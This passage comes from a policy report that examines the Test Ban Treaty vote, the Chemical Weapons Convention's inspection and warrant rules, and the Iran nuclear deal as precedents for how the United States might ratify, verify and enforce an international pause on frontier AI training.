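Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for two years. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leadership unexpectedly agreed to hold a vote about two weeks later. Clinton had not secured the votes, and the hearings lasted only a few days.

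On October 7, 1999, the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that stewardship was going well. But they could not guarantee that it would always be able to replace testing, since some of its main tools were years from completion, and Paul Robinson of Sandia was openly doubtful. The three soon issued a joint statement expressing confidence in the program, provided that Congress kept funding it, but the treaty's opponents could already quote their testimony. Newspapers had also reported that the CIA could not reliably monitor very small Russian tests.

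Experts also supported the treaty, including 32 Nobel laureates in physics and the serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Six former defense secretaries opposed it. Richard Lugar, the Republican senator best known for his work on arms control, announced that he would vote no. Clinton asked for a postponement and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a few Republicans blocked it. On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans voted for it. Bower (2008) notes that observers considered the rejection the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

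Senators had asked the laboratory directors for an assurance about a permanent treaty that no careful scientist could give. Senators who were merely unsure could justify voting no, and because consent takes two-thirds, just over a third of the chamber could block the treaty. The same uncertainty has helped keep the moratorium in place, because whoever wants to resume testing has to make the case for it, and the experts' doubts have never been strong enough to justify it. Since 2002 the law has required the laboratory directors to assess the stockpile every year, and in 2024 the head of the agency that maintains the warheads said there were no technical reasons to test.

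### Why hawks pay less for the Senate's consent

Republican presidents have usually had an easier time than Democrats getting arms control treaties through the Senate. Kreps and colleagues dispute the popular explanation that only a hawk like Nixon could have gone to China. They think a dove could have gone too, but that "his ticket would have been more expensive". They call this difference the ratification premium and study it using a mathematical model and four treaties.

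In the model, each politician weighs military strength against everything else the country could spend money on. If *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military at home, *f* the rival's share and *g* the value a politician places on military advantage, the politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

A hawk has a high *g*. Suppose both countries spend 25 percent. By this formula, a politician with *g* = 1 would keep spending at 25 percent, and a dove with *g* = 0.64 would want to cut it to 15 percent even if the rival cut nothing.

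The president knows whether the rival is likely to keep its side of a treaty, and most senators do not. When a hawk proposes cuts, senators can infer that the rival is trustworthy, because otherwise a hawk would not want the deal. A dove might want the cuts even if the rival were untrustworthy. The senator with the deciding vote must therefore sometimes reject a dove's treaty, even a good one, because otherwise a dove could get a bad one through.

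A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who specializes in defense and has seen the same intelligence. Such a senator usually wants a concession in return, most often more spending on weapons the treaty does not cover. If the concession is moderate, other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know about the bargain, because the specialist would have demanded much more to support an unsafe treaty.

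Kreps and colleagues then compare two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | What the president gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon | New submarines and bombers that his administration wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter | A defense increase of about 4 percent, up from 3 | Withdrawn after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan |
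| Moscow Treaty (2002) | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | Unanimous consent |
| New START (2010) | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

The Moscow Treaty and New START offer the closest comparison. They set similar limits, and New START had stronger verification, yet Obama needed months of bargaining to win the Senate's approval. His administration contacted Jon Kyl, the senator whom Republicans trusted on the subject, at least thirty times. Kyl eventually withdrew his support, and Obama had to find another endorser, Bob Corker of Tennessee. SALT II is weaker evidence that concessions could have secured ratification. Kreps and colleagues argue that Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who had demanded the increase in defense spending, was close to endorsing the treaty before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the Senate never voted on it.

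Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's hawkishness from everything else that changed between 1972 and 2010. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that a senator who dislikes a treaty behaves the same way in their model as one who only wants to deny the other party a success, so part of the premium may be partisanship. If so, any president whose opponents hold a third of the Senate would have to concede more to win consent. They also treat the rival as passive, although a real one might back out after seeing what the president had promised the hawks. They point out that few interest groups lobby on arms control. Many lobby on trade, so a president would have to offer concessions to more people there.

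Several studies find that voters trust hawks more than doves when they make peace. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) objects that this research neglects the foreign partner. The hawk's advantage depends on voters being able to punish a leader, so it should be weaker or absent in an autocracy. On his account, Reagan could win domestic support for arms control, and Gorbachev, a dove who did not have to fear voters, made him willing to try. Without a willing partner, an American hawk would have no agreement to submit to the Senate.

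The testing record only partly fits the theory. Kennedy's safeguards look very much like the extra concessions the theory predicts, and he made them to the right people. Clinton also made a concession, a multibillion-dollar program for the laboratories, but he had no hawkish Republican senator to vouch for the treaty. Nixon, Reagan and the elder Bush could have won the Senate's consent to a full ban with the fewest concessions, but none of them wanted one. The model allows for this, since a sufficiently hawkish president won't sign any treaty, however easily he could win consent.

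### The unratified moratorium

The 1999 vote did not restart American testing. The 1992 ban had already ended by its own terms because India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. Since then, only presidential policy has prevented underground tests. George W. Bush did not test, although he opposed the treaty. Obama supported it but never asked for another vote. The first Trump administration reaffirmed the moratorium in 2018, but in 2020 its officials discussed a test, which some advocates thought would help in arms talks with Russia and China.

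A pause without the Senate's consent has outlasted the 1958 moratorium by more than thirty years. This is partly because the United States gives up little by not testing. It has conducted more than half of the world's nuclear explosions and has the best computers for using the results. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that a new round of testing would let Russia and China catch up, and experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) made the same point. Restarting is also slow. The government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and environmental and safety rules account for more of the delay than engineering does. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency, but a new administration would probably still need a good part of its term to resume testing.

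An AI pause would have neither advantage to the same degree. Companies could resume training in existing data centers within days or weeks, and they would lose money until they did. The testing moratorium is good evidence that a promise can last without ratification when each new president still finds it convenient, but much weaker evidence that it can last when keeping it becomes more expensive every year.

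In October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He cited parity with rivals, not any fault in American weapons. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Pentagon does not test warheads, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile launches. The energy secretary, whose department would conduct any explosion, said the planned tests would not involve a nuclear one. By October 2026 the United States had still not resumed explosive nuclear testing.

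Two proposals in Congress would replace the president's discretion with law. The RESTRAIN Act, which Representative Dina Titus of Nevada introduced on October 31, 2025, would ban explosive nuclear tests and any federal spending on them (congress.wiki, *RESTRAIN Act*). It had made no progress by May 2026. An amendment submitted in the House in June 2026 would require the president to give 180 days' notice of a test and wait for Congress to approve it by law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If the president wanted to test because another country had, two-thirds of all senators would have to agree. A two-thirds requirement, like the one that defeated the treaty in 1999, would then protect the moratorium, though a later Congress could repeal the requirement by ordinary legislation.

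The argument about detection has also returned. In 2026 the administration accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Russia and China deny testing, according to the Associated Press' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Conducts Nonproliferation Experiment to Strengthen America’s Nuclear Explosion Detection Capabilities* (2026) announced that the government had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on September 30, 2026, to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) explains that the blast imitated a decoupled explosion,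 the technique Latter worked out in 1959.

Inspectors at Lop Nur might have resolved the dispute. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for short-notice inspections, but only once it enters into force, which cannot happen until the United States and eight other countries ratify it. Senators who opposed the treaty in 1999 because they feared undetected cheating therefore also rejected inspections that would help to detect it. The administration is now trying to arrange something similar outside the treaty. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that it was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

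## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspections, courts and Congress's conditions

An AI pause would send inspectors mostly to private property, unlike the visits to government nuclear sites that American and Chinese officials were discussing in October 2026. The closest American precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Ordinary companies make and use many of the same chemicals, so the treaty covers commercial plants as well as arsenals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, President Clinton told the Senate that international inspectors would routinely check the chemical industry. They could also make challenge inspections anywhere else in the country if another member suspected a violation.

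Several proposals for AI borrow from this system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends audits of major data centers, plus challenge inspections when a government suspects someone has exceeded a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues note that members of the convention declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Because those were weapons plants, they are a less useful precedent for AI than what Congress and the courts did when the treaty applied to private companies and individuals.

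### From signature to statute

The United States signed the convention in Paris on January 13, 1993, a week before George H. W. Bush left office. Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Foreign Relations Committee held six days of hearings in 1994 and, in the next Congress, recommended approval, but the treaty apparently lacked the votes and never reached the floor. In 1997, with the convention due to take effect on April 29, the Senate removed it from the committee and consented on April 24 by 74 votes to 26.

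The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval. The Congressional Record shows that months of negotiation had produced 33. The Senate dropped five "killer" conditions that would have prevented Clinton from ratifying, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out the remaining 28.

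The convention is not self-executing. It requires each member to pass criminal laws that apply its bans to people and companies. Congress did so on October 21, 1998, as part of a spending bill. Until then, the United States had belonged to the treaty for almost eighteen months without a statute that could make a chemical company admit an inspector. To meet the draft halt agreement's 120-day deadline for registering AI chips, Congress would need to pass its implementing statute before ratification.

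The United States eventually kept its main promise. It destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The work continued under five presidents from both parties.

### The Senate's conditions

The U.S. Senate (1997) made its conditions binding on the president. Several protect the Senate's own role, and others protect American companies. An AI pause would probably lead to similar demands.

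| Condition | What it requires | Possible equivalent in an AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The president must submit amendments to the Senate as treaties. | A Senate vote on changes to the agreement |
| 9 | The president must certify each year that limits on the most dangerous chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate business. | A yearly certification about AI companies |
| 16 | The United States withholds half its dues if the treaty organization's staff leak business secrets, cause losses and keep their legal immunity. | The same penalty for leaked code or model weights |
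| 18 | Samples taken in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory. | A ban on taking training records or copies of models abroad |
| 22 | American dues may not exceed $25 million a year, with adjustments for inflation. | A cap on payments to the international body |
| 23 | The president must tell the Senate about proposed additions to the list of controlled chemicals. | Notice of proposed changes to a compute threshold |
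| 28 | Inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses consent. | The same rule for data centers |

Under Condition 13, if another country's serious violation continues for a year after the president identifies it, the president must ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued US membership. This requirement would give opponents of a treaty a scheduled occasion to argue for withdrawal, though it does not force withdrawal if the Senate refuses.

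In condition 25, the Senate declared that it intends to consider militarily significant limits on American "armaments" only as Article II treaties. If a president submitted an AI pause as ordinary legislation, opponents would cite this declaration. But a later Senate could ignore it because it only states an intention, and the president's lawyers could reply that commercial AI models are not armaments.

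### What inspectors cannot do

The convention depends on inspectors seeing what a government would prefer to hide. Congress limited inspections in two ways, only one of which came from the Senate's list of conditions.

The larger limit is in the 1998 act, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The act does not require the president to consult anyone or to offer inspectors an alternative. The convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, but it gives the country no general right to turn them away. A refusal could therefore be legal under U.S. law and still breach the treaty. No government had requested a challenge inspection by 2024, so nobody knows how other members would respond to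 a refusal.

A similar exception could do more damage to an AI pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some data centers run classified government networks, which makes physical inspection politically difficult. The armed forces and intelligence agencies also use commercial AI, so a president could plausibly describe almost any leading company's main data center as a national security site. China could do the same with its own data centers. For either country to trust the inspections, the exception would have to be much narrower than the chemical one. For example, it could let the president exclude a listed set of government facilities, with a cap on their total computing power.

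The ban on sending samples abroad protects companies' trade secrets. It also means that if inspectors cannot settle a question at the plant, a laboratory in the inspected country has to do the analysis. The act also lets the plant's owner decide who takes the sample. A government that wanted to hide something could adopt the same rules and cite the American law.

A rule that data stay in the country might hinder AI inspections less than chemical ones, because inspectors could examine training records on a computer inside the data center if they could verify the computer and the records. The act also keeps inspectors away from research data unless the convention requires access. That protection would be a bigger problem for AI, since an AI company's research data may be the evidence inspectors need. An AI agreement would have to state explicitly that inspectors can examine training code and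 logs.

### Consent first, then a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a workplace when the owner objected. The Court also made this warrant, known as an administrative warrant, fairly easy to obtain, because inspectors did not need evidence against the particular business if they had chosen it under a neutral plan.

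Congress applied the same approach to foreign inspectors. Federal officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". They can then go to a judge, normally without the owner present. The proof they need depends on the type of inspection.

For a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. They must show that the plant has a legal duty to report its chemicals, that the visit will check those reports, and that the treaty organization selected the site properly. If the application meets these requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. A computer chooses among the lowest-risk plants by weighted random selection. Most plants can receive no more than two routine inspections a year.

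A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant unless the owner consents. Officials must give the judge sworn evidence of probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law, and must describe exactly what they will search. The evidence can include whatever the accusing government has supplied. If the judge finds it too weak, the inspection cannot go ahead. The convention partly allows for this, because its inspection rules take account of a country's constitutional limits on searches. Once a judge has issued the warrant, willfully blocking the inspectors is illegal.

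Large AI data centers would fit the routine procedure well. Congress could require owners to register clusters above a certain size, and registration would make a site eligible for an administrative warrant. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large clusters are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. In the 1990s, the pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing such secrets.

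Continuous monitoring is harder to authorize by warrant, because a warrant under the chemical weapons act must give the dates on which the inspection starts and ends, whereas *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests monitoring the chips constantly with security cameras. Congress would probably have to make such monitoring a condition of a license to operate a large cluster. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, though computing lacks the long history of regulation that those four industries share.

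Hidden clusters are the hardest case, because a judge would want evidence about a specific building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for them with infrared satellite images, suppliers' records and public information. Heat and heavy power use would not establish much on their own, since more than 80 percent of the electricity data centers use goes to work other than AI, according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A record showing that 500 restricted chips went to an address whose owner had never registered them would be far more persuasive. Tracking chips from the factory would therefore help inspectors both decide where to look and get warrants.

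American judges can issue a warrant within the 24 hours that the draft halt agreement allows, but an accusing government may not want to show a foreign court how it got its intelligence. If it withholds the evidence, its inspectors may never be allowed in.

### Migratory birds and the reach of a treaty

A warrant addresses the owner's objection to a search. State governments object separately that treaties can give Congress power over matters the Constitution leaves to the states.

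The main precedent is a case about migratory birds. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect them, and two federal courts struck it down, ruling that the states controlled wild game. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds. Congress passed a new law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it.

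The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the state's claim in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), with two justices dissenting. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to make treaties, and that Congress may pass whatever laws are necessary and proper to carry out a valid treaty, even if it could not have passed the same laws without one. Holmes also thought the birds needed national and international action because they crossed borders and no state could protect them alone.

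The treaty power still has limits under *Holland*. Holmes upheld the bird treaty only after finding that it violated no express prohibition in the Constitution. The First and Fourth Amendments are such prohibitions, so an AI treaty could expand Congress's power over the states but not its power to censor researchers or search laboratories.

### Bond v. United States

The chemical weapons act brought *Holland* back to the Supreme Court through the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. Bond learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to cause a rash (Rietiker 2014, *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court*). The friend once suffered a minor burn, which she rinsed with water.

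Local authorities did not pursue the case, so federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The legal definition, which Congress had copied almost word for word from the convention, covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty, received a six-year sentence and appealed, arguing that the law invaded the states' authority over ordinary crime. None of the Senate's 28 conditions dealt with criminal penalties.

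In 2014 all nine justices agreed that her conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question, which left *Holland* in place. He held that courts need a clear indication from Congress before they read a law as reaching purely local crimes, and the act gave none. On the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal offense.

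The other three justices thought the act plainly covered Bond and that Congress had no power to pass it on the basis of the treaty. They gave different reasons:

- Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, argued that the power to make a treaty does not include the power to carry it out. Congress would need some other power listed in the Constitution.
- Thomas argued that treaties may regulate dealings with other nations but not purely domestic affairs.
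- Samuel Alito would have limited treaties to matters of legitimate international concern. As SCOTUSblog notes, he joined only part of Scalia's opinion.

Scalia feared that the federal government could escape any limit on its power by finding a willing treaty partner. After the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, for example, Congress could bring it back through a treaty with Latvia. Warshawsky (2024), in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, accepts part of this worry but thinks Scalia's solution would leave the treaty power with little force. A president may agree to ban something at home because that is the only way to get a rival to ban it too. This argument suits an AI pause well, because the United States would be restricting its own companies mainly to secure the same restriction in China, rather than as a pretext for taking power from the states.

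Congress might not need *Holland* to enforce a pause. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states, a power that the Congressional Research Service notes the Court did not consider in *Bond*. Companies that train frontier models buy chips and electricity in national markets and sell their services in every state, so Congress could almost certainly regulate them without a treaty. The treaty power would matter more for regulating a student who trains a model at home or a professor who publishes a better training method for free.

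*Bond* also affects how Congress should write the law. A ban on training above a stated number of operations is easier to defend than a ban on "superintelligence" with a definition copied from an international agreement. If Congress wants to cover private individuals and state universities, it should name them, because a court might otherwise read the statute more narrowly than the agreement. Rietiker argues that the justices similarly narrowed the convention in *Bond* by treating it as mainly a response to war and terrorism, when its text also applies in peacetime. He does not think the United States would have breached the treaty by not prosecuting Bond, since governments may choose which minor offenses to prosecute. A government would find it much harder to excuse ignoring a large training run.

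### When an international body changes the rules

An AI agreement would need regular updates, and a case about a pesticide shows how American courts might treat them. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judges Randolph and Edwards (2006) considered a decision under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The protocol required developed countries to stop making and using methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil, by 2005, but its members could agree on exceptions for critical uses.

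In March 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for the following year, including 7,659 tons of new production. They also agreed that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted the full amount of new production, although American stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the agency had broken the law by ignoring the members' decision.

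The court ruled against the group. Congress had told the agency to act consistently with the protocol, but the members' later decisions were not part of the protocol. Treating those decisions as law would mean that Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body, or that other governments could amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. Randolph wrote that if the United States made a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and the three governments later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American law had changed.

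Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. Edwards stressed in his concurrence that the ruling did not decide what happens when a treaty commits the United States to obey an international tribunal. The court also distinguished the members' decisions from "adjustments", a formal way to tighten the protocol without amending it. Congress had expressly included adjustments in its definition of the protocol. Congress had also told the agency that its schedule for phasing out methyl bromide could not be stricter than the protocol's schedule as of October 21, 1998, the day the chemical weapons act became law.

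Congress could use any of these approaches for AI. Suppose again that an international body lowers the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, this time just before an American company starts a run of 5 × 10²³.

| What Congress wrote | Can the company go ahead under American law? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 10²⁴, with no mention of changes | Yes, although the United States would probably breach the agreement | The 45-mile-per-hour example |
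| A limit no stricter than the agreement's on the day the law passed | Yes, and an agency could not stop it under that law | The 1998 methyl bromide rule |
| Permission for an agency to adopt lower limits | Yes, until the agency issues a new rule | EPA's rules on critical uses |
| A limit that includes later changes by the international body | Probably not, but the company could challenge the law in court | The Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol |

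Automatic changes would be fastest, but they would raise the constitutional problem that the court avoided, and a criminal penalty would make a judge more cautious. Letting an American agency make the changes is safer, because the court confirmed that the executive branch can follow international decisions as long as it stays within existing statutes and treaties. But a president who disliked the new threshold could tell the agency to do nothing.

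Suing over that inaction may also be difficult. The environmental group could sue because an expert had estimated how many additional cancers the methyl bromide would cause, which implied that two to four of its nearly 500,000 members would become ill. A group that opposed a training run would have to persuade a judge that the run created a measurable risk to its own members, and experts' estimates of that risk differ by orders of magnitude.

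The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for updating its list of controlled chemicals. The Senate's condition 23 requires the president to notify the Foreign Relations Committee within ten days of a proposed addition, report on its likely effects on industry, and consult the Senate before the treaty's Executive Council acts. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a group of Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in England that March. The change took effect in June 2020.

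A twenty-month delay may be acceptable for nerve agents, because chemists rarely invent new ones, but AI training methods improve much faster. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold that was right when governments proposed it would be about six times too high by the time it became binding.

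## The Iran nuclear deal: an agreement made and ended by presidents

Unlike Clinton with the Chemical Weapons Convention, President Obama did not ask for the Senate's consent to his nuclear deal with Iran. Iran concluded the deal on July 14, 2015, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (weapons use about 90 percent) and stockpile at most 300 kilograms of it. It would also admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the other governments would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

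The deal is the closest American precedent for an AI pause that a president makes without Congress. It took effect in January 2016, and the next president left it 28 months later.

### Why Obama chose a political commitment

Republicans held 54 of the Senate's 100 seats in 2015, and a treaty would have needed 67 votes. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that July that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Obama therefore made a political commitment. In November 2015 the State Department told Representative Mike Pompeo that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it.

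This spared Obama a vote he would have lost. It also let the United States restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated, without arguing about whether doing so broke a treaty.

The main drawback was that Obama could not promise Iran permanent sanctions relief. Congress had imposed the most important sanctions by statute, and only Congress could repeal them. But the statutes let a president waive many of them for limited periods, often 120 or 180 days, and renew the waivers. In practice, the United States promised to keep renewing them. The negotiators agreed that the United States would wait until October 2023 to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions, by which time Obama's successor could have served most of two terms.

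Foreign banks and companies could see that the sanctions might return within months, and many stayed out of Iran. Boeing took the risk and agreed in December 2016 to sell 80 aircraft to Iran's national airline. The Treasury canceled Boeing's license in 2018, before the company had delivered any of them.

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal and gave its participants a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises. No other country could veto the restoration. Iran had no equivalent protection against an American exit, and its only real remedy was to stop honoring its own commitments.

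### The senators' letter

On March 9, 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*, from Senator Tom Cotton's office, gives the full text. The senators warned that if Congress did not approve an agreement, they would consider it a deal between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would stay in office much longer.

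Obama accused the senators who signed the letter of making "common cause with the hardliners in Iran", according to the Belfer Center's *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*. Democrats called the letter a stunt. Christian Today's *Republicans warn Iran that nuclear deal might not outlast Obama presidency* described it as an unusual partisan intervention that could undermine delicate talks, and reported that Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed it as a "propaganda ploy".

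The senators were right about the most important legal point, that a later president could revoke the deal, as one did. But their support would have made the American promise more believable. By announcing that they would not feel bound by it, they gave Iran a reason to hold back concessions that would be hard to reverse. An opposition party could give China the same reason to hold back while a president was negotiating an AI pause, by publicly telling Beijing that the next administration would resume training.

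### A law that let a minority protect the deal

Congress responded in May 2015 with the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act*. Its main author was Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who had helped Obama win consent to New START and was one of seven Republican senators who did not sign the letter. The Senate passed the act 98 to 1, with Cotton opposed.

The act covers any agreement with Iran about its nuclear program, including a political commitment. The president must send Congress the text within five days, with an assessment of how well the United States can verify Iran's compliance. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it arrived in the summer of 2015. Until the review ends, the president may not ease statutory sanctions under the agreement. After that, the president may ease them unless Congress has enacted a resolution of disapproval.

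Under the act, the deal therefore did not need Congress's approval. To block it, opponents had to pass a resolution that Obama could veto, and then override his veto with two-thirds of both houses. A treaty, by contrast, needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

| Route in 2015 | Senators Obama needed, if all 100 voted |
|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 to consent |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Usually 60 to end debate, plus a majority of the House |
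| Political commitment under the review act | 41 to block a vote on disapproval, or 34 to sustain a veto |
| Support he actually had | 42 |

The act did not protect a disapproval resolution from the filibuster, which lets 41 senators prevent a vote by keeping debate going. On September 10, 2015, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate, two short of the 60 needed. Two more attempts failed the following week. The House voted 269 to 162 to reject a resolution approving the deal. The deal went ahead even though majorities in both houses had opposed it.

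Because of the filibuster, Obama did not have to use his veto, but the deal would probably have survived without the filibuster. Sanction Law's *Assessing the Fate of State Sanctions on Iran* noted during the review that he already had nearly enough votes to sustain a veto.

Some opponents, including Representative Peter Roskam, argued that the 60-day review had never legally begun, according to Ballotpedia's *Iran nuclear agreement*. The act requires the president to submit all related materials, and Obama had not sent Congress two agreements between Iran and the IAEA. The administration went ahead with the deal despite this objection.

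### What Washington could ask of the states

State governments had their own sanctions. Thirty states and the District of Columbia restricted investment by pension funds and other public bodies in companies that did business in Iran, according to advocacy group figures that Niquette reported for *Governing*. Florida had withdrawn more than $1.1 billion since 2007.

Under paragraph 25 of the deal, if a state or local law prevented the promised sanctions relief, the United States would take "appropriate steps" using whatever authority it had. It would also "actively encourage" state and local officials to respect the new federal policy. According to Steptoe's *The JCPOA and State Sanctions Laws Part 2*, Kerry confirmed to Congress that the deal left state sanctions laws in force, and said that the administration would urge states not to interfere if Iran complied.

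The administration had little choice, because a political commitment is not law and so could not displace a state statute. In 2000 the Supreme Court had struck down a Massachusetts boycott of companies trading with Burma, but because the boycott obstructed a federal statute. For Iran, a 2010 federal sanctions act weakened any claim that federal law overrode the states' measures, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed out. Some political scientists nevertheless argued in Good Authority's *Most U.S. states have sanctions against Iran. Here’s why that’s a problem* that state sanctions intruded on the president's power over foreign policy.

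On April 8, 2016, Stephen Mull, the official in charge of carrying out the deal, wrote to the governors. He asked them to consider whether the deal had already addressed the concerns behind their states' laws, according to Lawfare. Abbott (2016), the governor of Texas, replied to Obama that the deal was "fundamentally flawed" and that Texas would keep its sanctions. He also asked the state legislature to strengthen them.

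These laws did limited damage, since they mostly governed how states invested their own money. State resistance could matter more to an AI pause that rested on a similar commitment. If the president promised Beijing that a data center would stop training large models, a governor who wanted the jobs could keep offering the center tax breaks and cheap power.

### How Trump left

The review act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. Trump certified twice in 2017, then refused in October, saying Iran had given too little in return.

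His refusal left the deal in force but gave congressional leaders 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The act limited Senate debate on such a bill to ten hours, so Democrats could not filibuster it. Republicans controlled both houses, but their leaders did not introduce a bill.

Trump then renewed the waivers in January 2018, but warned that he would not do so again unless European governments agreed to tougher terms. On May 8, four days before the next important deadline, he announced that the United States was leaving the deal. It reimposed the sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

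No law prevented Trump from leaving the deal. It required no notice period, and he was free to withhold the sanctions waivers. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act restricted a president's power to ease sanctions but not to restore them.

Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms. Important limits would expire after 10 or 15 years, and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the militias it supported. He also cited documents that Israel had taken from an archive in Tehran, which indicated that Iran had lied about its earlier work on nuclear weapons. He did not base his decision on a finding by the inspectors that Iran had broken the nuclear limits. The day after his announcement, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran had twice exceeded its limit on heavy water in 2016, by less than a ton each time, and had corrected the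 excess.

An AI pause could fail in the same way even if its inspections worked perfectly, because a president could be confident that China was complying and still think the pause had been a bad bargain from the start.

The deal contained no binding promise that Iran could enforce, so Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods and parts needed for civil aircraft safety from the renewed sanctions. The same day, Pompeo announced that the United States would end the treaty.

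### Iran's response

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment, and in January 2020 it stopped observing the limit on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

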